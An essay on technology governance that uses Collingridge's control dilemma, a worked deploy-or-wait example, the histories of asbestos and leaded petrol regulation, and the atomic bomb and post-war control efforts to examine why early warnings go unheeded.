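One of Collingridge's examples of early ignorance was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Its members could see the dust, but they had no way of knowing how many people cars would kill, or how far towns would spread once most families owned one.

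Lock-in has several causes. Companies that have built factories want to recover their money, and their workers want to keep their jobs. Other technologies and people's habits also adapt to the technology already in use. A town that has put its shops an hour's walk from its houses can't restrict cars without moving the shops or running buses. Collingridge added that very large, specialised plants leave few alternatives, and that dogmatic experts make control harder.

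He doubted that forecasting could solve the problem. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage in the meantime and is cheap to fix. People can make decisions easier to correct by keeping several technologies in use, choosing designs that tolerate errors, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. A country with fifty small power stations can close a faulty one with far less disruption than a country with two giant ones.

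*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* reconstructs the dilemma as a formal argument in which a technology is always at either an early or a late stage. This leaves out the possibility that people learn enough while change is still easy. The dilemma holds only if the technology is locked in before people know enough to justify controlling it. People also sometimes act on incomplete knowledge, as governments did with the ozone treaty and biologists did when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments.

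### What waiting is worth

In an invented example, deploying a technology earns 10 in each of two periods but has a 20 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. A developer that waits one period learns whether the loss would occur, and deploys only if it wouldn't.

| Situation | Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, irreversible harm | Deploy now | $10 + 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = 0$ |
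| No rival, irreversible harm | Wait | $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ |
| 50% chance that a rival deploys meanwhile | Wait | $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times (-20) = -6$ |
| No rival, harm can be undone for 10 | Deploy now | $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times (10 - 10) = 16$ |

A rival that deploys takes the whole gain and exposes everyone to the loss, so a developer that waited loses 20 on average. If the rival's chance of deploying is $r$, waiting is worth $8 - 28r$. Assuming that deploying now keeps the rival out, the developer should wait only if $r$ is below about 29 per cent. A rival with the same fears will make the same calculation, so the two may race.

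If the developer can undo the harm after the first period, before the loss occurs, deploying now is worth twice as much as waiting. At worst, the developer earns 10 and spends it on undoing the harm. So deploying early can make sense either because rivalry has removed the value of waiting or because the harm is reversible.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a decision about whether to develop wild land. The owner can preserve the land this year and still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. The chance to learn more therefore makes preservation more valuable, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this extra value of keeping the option open "quasi-option value".

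In the invented example it is 8, because the whole benefit of waiting comes from learning. A developer that waited and learned nothing could either deploy blindly in the second period, for an expected value of $10 - 20 = -10$, or never deploy, for 0. Neither would be better than deploying at the start.

This is a serious difficulty because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, a technology's effects often become evident only when people deploy it more widely. A small trial can help. If the developer deploys at a tenth of full scale in the first period, it earns 1 and risks a loss of 10. If that is enough to reveal the danger, the trial is worth $1 - 2 + 8 = 7$, almost as much as learning without any deployment. But the calculation assumes that the harm shows up within one period and that a smaller trial does proportionally less harm, which isn't true of an organism that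 can spread by itself.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects histories of hazards that governments were slow to control. One of the oldest is asbestos, a fireproof mineral that manufacturers used in insulation, brake linings and more than a hundred other products.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said that of the ten people working in his room when he started, only he was still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care over dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.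 That same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

British officials finally surveyed asbestos workers in the late 1920s. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that 66 per cent of those who had worked with the material for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a disease that scars the lungs. That was probably an underestimate, because the survey left out people already too ill to work. The government issued the world's first asbestos regulations in 1931, but they applied only to parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover people such as insulation workers, who often breathed more dust. Officials brought two prosecutions under the regulations in 37 years.

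In 1955 Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had commissioned the study, but its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, which took about 40 years to appear. Most experts accepted the link by 1964, yet Britain set new limits in 1969 without taking cancer into account. In 1999 Britain banned all asbestos, 101 years after Deane's warning.

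Ignorance explains some of this delay, since nobody knew about mesothelioma in 1906. Gee and Greenberg also describe a problem they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos factories were becoming less dusty, so by the time workers fell ill, manufacturers could say the illness came from conditions that no longer existed. Testing that claim took another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions had changed again.

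Officials could have controlled asbestos dust without knowing that it caused cancer. The warnings of 1898 to 1906 justified a proper survey, and the survey justified strict rules for everyone who handled asbestos. Those rules would also have prevented some of the cancers that nobody had foreseen. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. The Dutch authorities expected a total of 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030.

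Asbestos had benefits, particularly in preventing fires. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, called it "often irreplaceable" and said it could save more lives than it endangered. But some American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most other uses by the 1970s. These spread slowly, partly because asbestos companies formed cartels to obstruct them. Asbestos was also cheap because its price left out much of the cost of the illness it caused, which fell on the sick workers, their families and the health service.

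### Leaded petrol

General Motors began putting lead in petrol as it tried to catch up with Ford. In the early 1920s it was second to Ford in car sales and wanted to compete with a more powerful Cadillac, but the fuel in the new engine ignited too early, causing a "knock". Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knock.

In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead from exhausts would be a "serious menace to the public health." The Surgeon General asked General Motors about it. Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data. He said the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

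In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began hallucinating and died within days. Four of his colleagues soon died, and the substance that poisoned them, a lead additive for petrol, killed at least six more people at two other sites. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had created to make the additive. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

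Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure or wider use might produce different results. It urged the government to continue the research, but the government didn't. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the industry paid for all studies of the additive for the next 40 years. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, also describes the industry financing scientists willing to support it.

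Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel for burning cleanly without knocking. Alcohol was expensive, but by 1925 other industrial countries were using it routinely in fuel blends. After investing in lead, Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, told the public that no other material known to science would prevent knocking.

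In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than their pre-industrial ancestors had. He lost research contracts after refusing the industry's money. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, later turned against leaded gasoline for a commercial reason. It announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new air-pollution rules, and lead ruins converters.

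The Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl and DuPont sued. A newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the agency estimated 30,000. An appeal court upheld the order in 1976, and the United States completed the phase-out in 1995. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

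### Why control came so late

| | Asbestos in Britain | Leaded petrol in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First official warning | 1898 | 1922 |
| First limits | 1931, for parts of manufacturing | 1926, voluntary |
| Effective control began | 1980s | 1976 |
| Use ended | 1999 | 1995 |
| Main opponents | Manufacturers such as Turner Brothers | Ethyl, DuPont, Standard Oil and, at first, General Motors |

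The warnings came when both industries were small. Asbestos mining was about twenty years old in 1898, and leaded petrol was not yet on sale when Clark wrote in 1922. In calendar time, $w$ came well before $l$, at least for measures such as dust control and a search for safer additives.

The clearest evidence that something other than ignorance caused the delay comes from comparing Germany and Britain. In 1971 both governments decided to reduce lead in petrol, after similar scientific advice. Germany set a limit of 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 grams by 1976 but postponed it, and didn't choose the 0.15 limit until 1981. Needleman and Gee's chapter suggests a possible reason, which is that Britain had Europe's largest factory making lead additives. The preface to *Late lessons*, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary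 decision‑making*, concludes from the whole collection that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

Collingridge could reply that people had suspicions in 1898 and 1922, but no proof. That is true of the lasting harm to the public from low levels of lead, which researchers demonstrated only in the 1970s. The question is then how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and who must supply it. At the 1925 conference, the health experts wanted the industry to show that leaded petrol was safe. The industry wanted them to show that it was dangerous, and its position prevailed for half a century. When the appeal judges upheld the lead limits in 1976, they held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm."

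The dilemma's claim that control becomes difficult later fits asbestos better than leaded petrol. Owners will spend billions safely removing asbestos from old buildings, and no one can reverse past exposure. Removing lead from petrol was much easier than its makers had claimed. In Germany the cost to the economy seems to have been insignificant, and blood lead in both countries fell as the regulations took effect, although the lead already in the soil will stay there for centuries. Industries that want to avoid control have good reason to exaggerate how hard a technology is to replace. The European Environment Agency, like Collingridge, recommended fewer technological "monopolies". If an alcohol fuel had already been on sale, the exaggeration about lead would have been harder to believe.

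### How often early warnings are wrong

In most of the Agency's cases, the warnings were right and governments failed to act on them, so the collection can't show how often acting on a warning would be a mistake. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks acting too soon is the greater danger. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should normally be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. He warned that if governments make policy for the worst case, the best case may never happen. This loss is easy to overlook because people don't complain about lacking something that was never invented, such as a new medicine.

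Thierer's approach works well when people can undo the harm, as the invented example shows. He also accepts precaution for some grave harms, such as those that are highly probable and irreversible. The hard cases are harms that are irreversible but unlikely. In the example, the loss has only a 20 per cent chance, so a rule that restricted only probable harms would let the developer deploy at once, even though waiting is worth 8 more.

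Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to find out how often early regulation had been a mistake. The editors of the Agency's first volume had asked industry representatives for examples, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. To count as a real one, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted on the suspected risk, and scientists must since have become highly confident (at least 67 per cent sure) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

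- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged extra planting because it expected a maize disease to return, and it didn't.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- From 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that officials believed could cause cancer in people.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills dangerous microbes.

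About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included cases where governments had never acted on the alarm or critics had considered only one of several dangers.

The swine-flu case shows how hard it can be to keep an option open. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One scientific adviser suggested making and storing a vaccine until the danger was clearer. Officials feared that they couldn't distribute it in time, since large outbreaks in 1957 had begun when people had received only about a quarter of the available doses. They vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. Storing the vaccine would have avoided most of that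 harm, but it would have been a serious mistake if the virus had returned and spread as fast as officials feared.

The count is useful evidence against the claim that most famous scares were baseless. Critics chose the cases, presumably ones that made regulators look foolish, yet real risks outnumbered false alarms by roughly seven to one. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis.

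Hansen and Tickner's study is weaker evidence that early rules do little damage. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objected to its definition, which counts an alarm only if the authorities took preventive action. That excludes a panic that drives a harmless product off the market without regulation. The definition also excludes rules that cost far more than they save because the risk is real but tiny, and this is probably a more common mistake than regulating a danger that doesn't exist. A list of famous scares will also miss inventions that people quietly abandoned because approval would have taken too long. These are Thierer's main concern, and Hansen and Tickner's method can't measure them.

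Even a perfect count of mistakes wouldn't settle the argument, because some mistakes are bigger than others. In the invented example, waiting is unnecessary four times out of five and loses 10 each time, but the fifth time it prevents a loss of 80. A regulator that always waited would be making the right choice, even though it would usually look overcautious.

### Where the law fails

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, questions the idea that law as a whole falls behind technology. Most law, including the law on fraud, still works when a new technology appears. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she distinguished four more specific problems. New conduct may need a law of its own. Courts may be unsure how an existing law applies, such as whether a frozen embryo is property. A rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters didn't foresee the new technology. Finally,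 a rule may have lost its purpose.

Bennett Moses's approach makes it easier to see what went wrong in both histories. The Public Health Service could hold a conference about leaded petrol in 1925 but had no power to ban it. That required a new law, which Congress eventually passed as the Clean Air Act of 1970. Britain had an asbestos law from 1931, but it covered too few workers and inspectors hardly enforced it. Lawmakers could have corrected either fault without waiting for more research on cancer or intelligence. However, her four problems don't include poor enforcement or industry pressure, and a government can identify exactly where its law fails without fixing it.

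Bennett Moses's view also implies that acting early is less risky. A government that has found a specific gap can fill it with a narrow rule, which is less likely to block useful inventions than a general restriction on a new technology. But the government has to find the gap first, and that is hardest when people are still discovering what the technology can do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about locking in a bad technology, but governments can also lock in bad rules, as OSHA did with the industry standards it adopted in the early 1970s. His advice applies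 to rules too. For example, a testing requirement that expires after three years is much easier to correct than a permanent ban.

The 2025 edition of the report described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can decide in advance which new evidence will trigger stronger measures, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Henderson had argued for the second approach to leaded petrol before the 1925 conference, saying that nobody should introduce it generally without "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public. Few products could meet that standard, so a workable requirement has to specify how much evidence is enough.

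## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The people who built the atomic bomb knew from the start that it was dangerous, because its purpose was destruction. Some of them also predicted an arms race more than a year before Hiroshima. Ignorance of the harm therefore explains much less of the failure to prepare than it does with asbestos or leaded petrol, so the bomb is a good case for studying the other causes.

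### A race with Germany

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft, telling President Franklin Roosevelt of the possibility and hinting that Germany was interested. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of one form of uranium might be enough. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they could think of no better answer to a German bomb than the threat of another one, so they wanted Britain to start work even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

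American leaders felt the same urgency but did not want the bomb only as a deterrent. Henry Stimson, Secretary of War from 1940 to 1945, recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that officials in 1941 and 1942 believed the Germans were ahead, and that the aim throughout the war was "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it."

Germany had almost abandoned its effort to build a bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and stopped directing the work. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues kept trying to build a reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans didn't know this. They spent about 2 billion dollars on the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb under General Leslie Groves.

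Groves sent a team of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got in building a bomb. In November 1944 the team's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. Groves wanted more proof, and Alsos kept searching until it captured the German reactor and its uranium in April 1945. But anyone who knew what Goudsmit had found had little reason to fear a German bomb after 1944.

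### Carrying on without the rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, resigned when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds for that reason. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat listed his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

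Rotblat's departure started no debate. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and said he was leaving because he was worried about his wife.

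Rotblat also remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down four decades later, so the wording is uncertain, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since his first weeks in charge. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had favoured a target outside Germany, the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. Groves later claimed that the target was "always expected to be Japan". If so, Makhijani sees a terrible irony, since fear of a German bomb had started the work.

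In the formal race model, a team that knows it has a long lead can be careful. Fear of a rival started the atomic bomb project, but nobody in charge proposed slowing down even though the United States had a long lead by the end of 1944. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people every week, and Stimson wrote that only a military weapon could justify spending so much in wartime. Officials also had future rivals to consider, and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, argued that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

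### Proposals for control in 1944

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research for Roosevelt, began thinking unusually early about the bomb's future after the war. He and Roosevelt discussed its control "at some length" in October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, but neither followed it up. A year later, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for presidential instructions "at the appropriate time" on post-war international relations.

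The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He wanted Britain and the United States to consult the Soviet Union before they used the bomb, while the three countries were still allies. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he argued that, without a timely agreement on control, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

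Winston Churchill met Niels Bohr for half an hour in May 1944. *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, by johnw, reports that Bohr's son Aage said Churchill lectured his visitors like schoolboys and had no interest in approaching the Soviets. Hillsdale College recounts that Churchill allegedly told Bohr the new bomb would just be bigger than existing ones. A few days later, Bohr wrote to Churchill that the work had needed much less effort than people might have expected, and that physicists kept finding easier methods (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). This implied that another country could catch up fairly quickly.

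Roosevelt listened to Bohr for an hour and a half in August and seemed sympathetic. But on 18 September, at Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill initialled a note rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb to seek an agreement on its control. The note's third clause, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt didn't show the note to his advisers. After he died they had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. Churchill sent it with a trusted officer, as recorded in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

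Four days after the Hyde Park talks, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records his embarrassment that the president had discussed post-war policy with Churchill before asking his own advisers. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, was in the room, so Bush couldn't say that too close a partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia. Roosevelt wanted to know whether he could trust Bohr. Bush thought Bohr's ideas included Anglo-American control of the bomb after the war, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

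Bush then went to Stimson. In his note of their talk, in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush described Stimson as "very pessimistic" about holding Roosevelt's attention long enough to get to the bottom of the subject. Stimson thought they should try anyway, even if they only completed the record.

On 30 September Bush and the chemist James Conant, his deputy on the project, gave Stimson a memorandum. They wrote that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years and that secrecy would not prevent an arms race. They also expected far more powerful hydrogen bombs. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors would have access to every atomic laboratory and factory and to military facilities.

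Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy. Stimson did raise its central question with him over lunch on 15 March 1945. He described two schools of thought about the future of the bomb, one favouring close, secret control by the countries that already had it and the other favouring international control with free access. He told Roosevelt that they must settle the matter "before the first projectile is used". Roosevelt agreed, but he died four weeks later, and the government had still not settled the matter when it used the bomb in August.

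It isn't clear that openness would have worked. In *Biological Warfare* (2012), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, describes how Bush tried out the idea on germ warfare in October 1944, because he could discuss it more freely than the bomb. Bush thought that if biologists everywhere met often and shared their results, a large secret weapons programme would probably come to light. Wellerstein objects that "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism", since a state can hide a programme or send scientists who lie. The inspectors in the September memorandum would have been a better safeguard, but Stalin was unlikely to admit them.

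Nobody knows whether approaching Stalin in 1944 would have changed Soviet policy. Soviet spies had told Moscow about the American project, and Stalin had started a small programme of his own in 1943, so he probably wouldn't have given up the idea of a bomb just because his allies confided in him. But secrecy was hiding little from the country most likely to compete, so Roosevelt and Churchill would have risked less by approaching Stalin than they thought.

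### From Roosevelt's death to Hiroshima

As a senator, Harry Truman had agreed not to look into a secret army project. He was president for almost two weeks before he learned in detail what it was. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), Stimson explained that he hadn't pressed for a meeting because of the pressure on the new president.

| Date in 1945 | Event | Days before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
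| 12 April | Roosevelt dies and Truman takes office | 116 |
| 25 April | Stimson and Groves brief Truman | 103 |
| 9 May | Interim Committee first meets | 89 |
| 1 June | Committee recommends using the bomb without warning | 66 |
| 16 July | First test, in New Mexico | 21 |
| 25 July | Army issues the order to bomb | 12 |
| 6 August | Hiroshima | 0 |

Stimson brought a memorandum to the meeting on 25 April. He expected that within four months there would be a bomb that could destroy a whole city, and thought that smaller nations or even groups might eventually make one. He warned that the world, in its "present state of moral advancement compared with its technical development", would then be at the mercy of the weapon. He thought control would require rights of inspection that no government had ever contemplated. Almost all of this was about the years after the war. Groves's report for the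 same meeting covered the factories, the timetable and the plans for using the bomb. Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that these plans had already taken shape.

Stimson then set up the Interim Committee to advise the president. He chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. The other members were James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became Secretary of State; Ralph Bard of the Navy; William Clayton of the State Department; and three leaders of wartime science, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton. Four physicists who had worked on the bomb, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee. Its subjects included public statements, a law to control atomic energy at home, international control and the use of the bomb against Japan.

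The Interim Committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Stimson wrote that the members "carefully considered" a detailed warning or a demonstration in an uninhabited place. They feared that the bomb might fail after the United States had announced it, and the country had very few bombs. Participants later remembered discussing a demonstration mainly over lunch on 31 May 1945. Their objections were reasonable, but lunch gave them little time to consider the question. The committee apparently held no session on whether to use the bomb at all. Stimson wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard a responsible member of the government suggest not using it.

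The members spent more time on international control and reached only a tentative conclusion. Bush and Conant wanted free exchange of information. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Byrnes wanted to press ahead and use the American monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The committee broadly followed Byrnes and favored keeping the American lead while seeking better political relations with Moscow, although keeping the lead was likely to make better relations harder to achieve.

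Under an agreement of August 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945, as *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes. The Interim Committee had already recommended scrapping the requirement.

### The scientists who objected

At the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee that included Szilard. In June 1945 it argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. The members predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. They thought international control was the alternative to a race, and that a surprise attack would make it harder to achieve.

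Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, sent the Franck Report to Stimson's office on 12 June with his own doubts attached. Four days later Oppenheimer's panel replied that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", though it also said it had no special competence in political and military problems. Harrison summarised the Franck Report's arguments for Stimson at the end of the month, but there is no sign that Truman saw the report.

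Szilard made a last attempt in July with a petition that about 68 project scientists signed. They asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms and to consider the arms race that using the bomb might begin, but did not rule out military use altogether. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe, and Truman never saw it.

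Bard, the Navy's member of the Interim Committee, also changed his mind and asked for a warning to Japan. Gar Alperovitz, a historian critical of the bombing, cites evidence that Bard discussed this with Truman. But the historian Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. If Bernstein is right, Bard did not make the case for a warning to Truman in person.

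The scientists did persuade the committee on one point. On 21 June it recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb and perhaps propose talks on its future. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he said nothing about talks.

### The attempt at control after the war

Stimson had advised Truman at Potsdam to be cautious about sharing atomic secrets with a police state. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written that September, Stimson (1945) gave up the hope of using the bomb to change Soviet society. He proposed approaching Moscow directly with an offer under which the United States might stop work on weapons if the Soviets did the same. He warned against starting with a large international conference or negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously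 on our hip".

The cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, his last day in office, mostly as if he had suggested giving away the secret. Polls that month found about 70 per cent of the public, and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, against sharing atomic secrets. Byrnes had gone to a foreign ministers' meeting in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but it didn't. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. By October, according to the Department of Energy, Byrnes wanted Truman to put off negotiations, and Bush thought the whole subject was in a "thoroughly chaotic condition".

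In November Truman and the leaders of Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission to work out control in stages. Stimson had advised against negotiating in that kind of forum. The State Department then had to produce a plan. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary, chaired a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, led the committee's consultants, and Oppenheimer did much of the thinking.

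The consultants' plan, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It separated "safe" activities, such as medical research, from "dangerous" ones. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or run the dangerous ones, including uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Because no country could legally have its own uranium plant, inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether one was peaceful. Finding one would be a warning, and other governments would have perhaps a year to respond before it produced a bomb. The consultants left out punishments because they thought a great power that broke the treaty would have to face the other powers anyway.

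Truman gave the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present to the United Nations. Baruch kept the plan's international authority but added penalties for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Acheson thought these changes gained nothing and would make Soviet agreement almost impossible. But a treaty without penalties would have had trouble in the US Senate.

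Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, leaving inspection for later. The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan partly over the veto, which protected Moscow in a body where it was usually outnumbered, and partly over foreigners owning and inspecting its industry. The order of events mattered at least as much, because each country wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped Soviet research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to give up those bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't making its own.

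In July the United States tested two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could do nothing without Soviet agreement, and the talks continued without result. Stalin had ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and on 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Bush and Conant had estimated three or four years, and the Soviet test came almost five years after they wrote, so they had been somewhat pessimistic, though much closer than Groves. Before the end of the year, Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, advised Truman on whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which Bush and Conant had also foreseen.

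### Whether anyone decided

*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) examines whether Truman decided to drop the bomb at all, rather than why he did. Wellerstein describes the project Truman inherited as "essentially self-sustaining" (Ross, 2026, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*). Those running it neither sought nor needed his input, and he was comfortable leaving it to subordinates. His only change was to remove Kyoto, the former capital, from the list of targets at Stimson's urging.

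Wellerstein goes further. He thinks Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, leading Truman to believe that Hiroshima was a military target rather than a city full of civilians. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, which calls his account "sensational", mentions two pieces of his evidence. Stimson's notes of his briefings never indicate that he told Truman civilians would be killed, and a sample announcement given to the president named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Stimson may, however, have said things he didn't write down. Truman called the targets military in his diary, but Bernstein and another historian, Richard Frank, allow that he may have been deceiving himself.

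The documents support Wellerstein's main argument better. The order of 25 July directed the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further ones as soon as they were ready, so bombing Nagasaki required no new decision. Truman's best-known handwritten instruction from those days was a reply to Stimson's cabled request that he approve a press statement (Stimson, 1945, *Stimson July 30, 1945 Memorandum and Truman's Response*). Truman seems not to have expected the second attack, and the day after it he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission.

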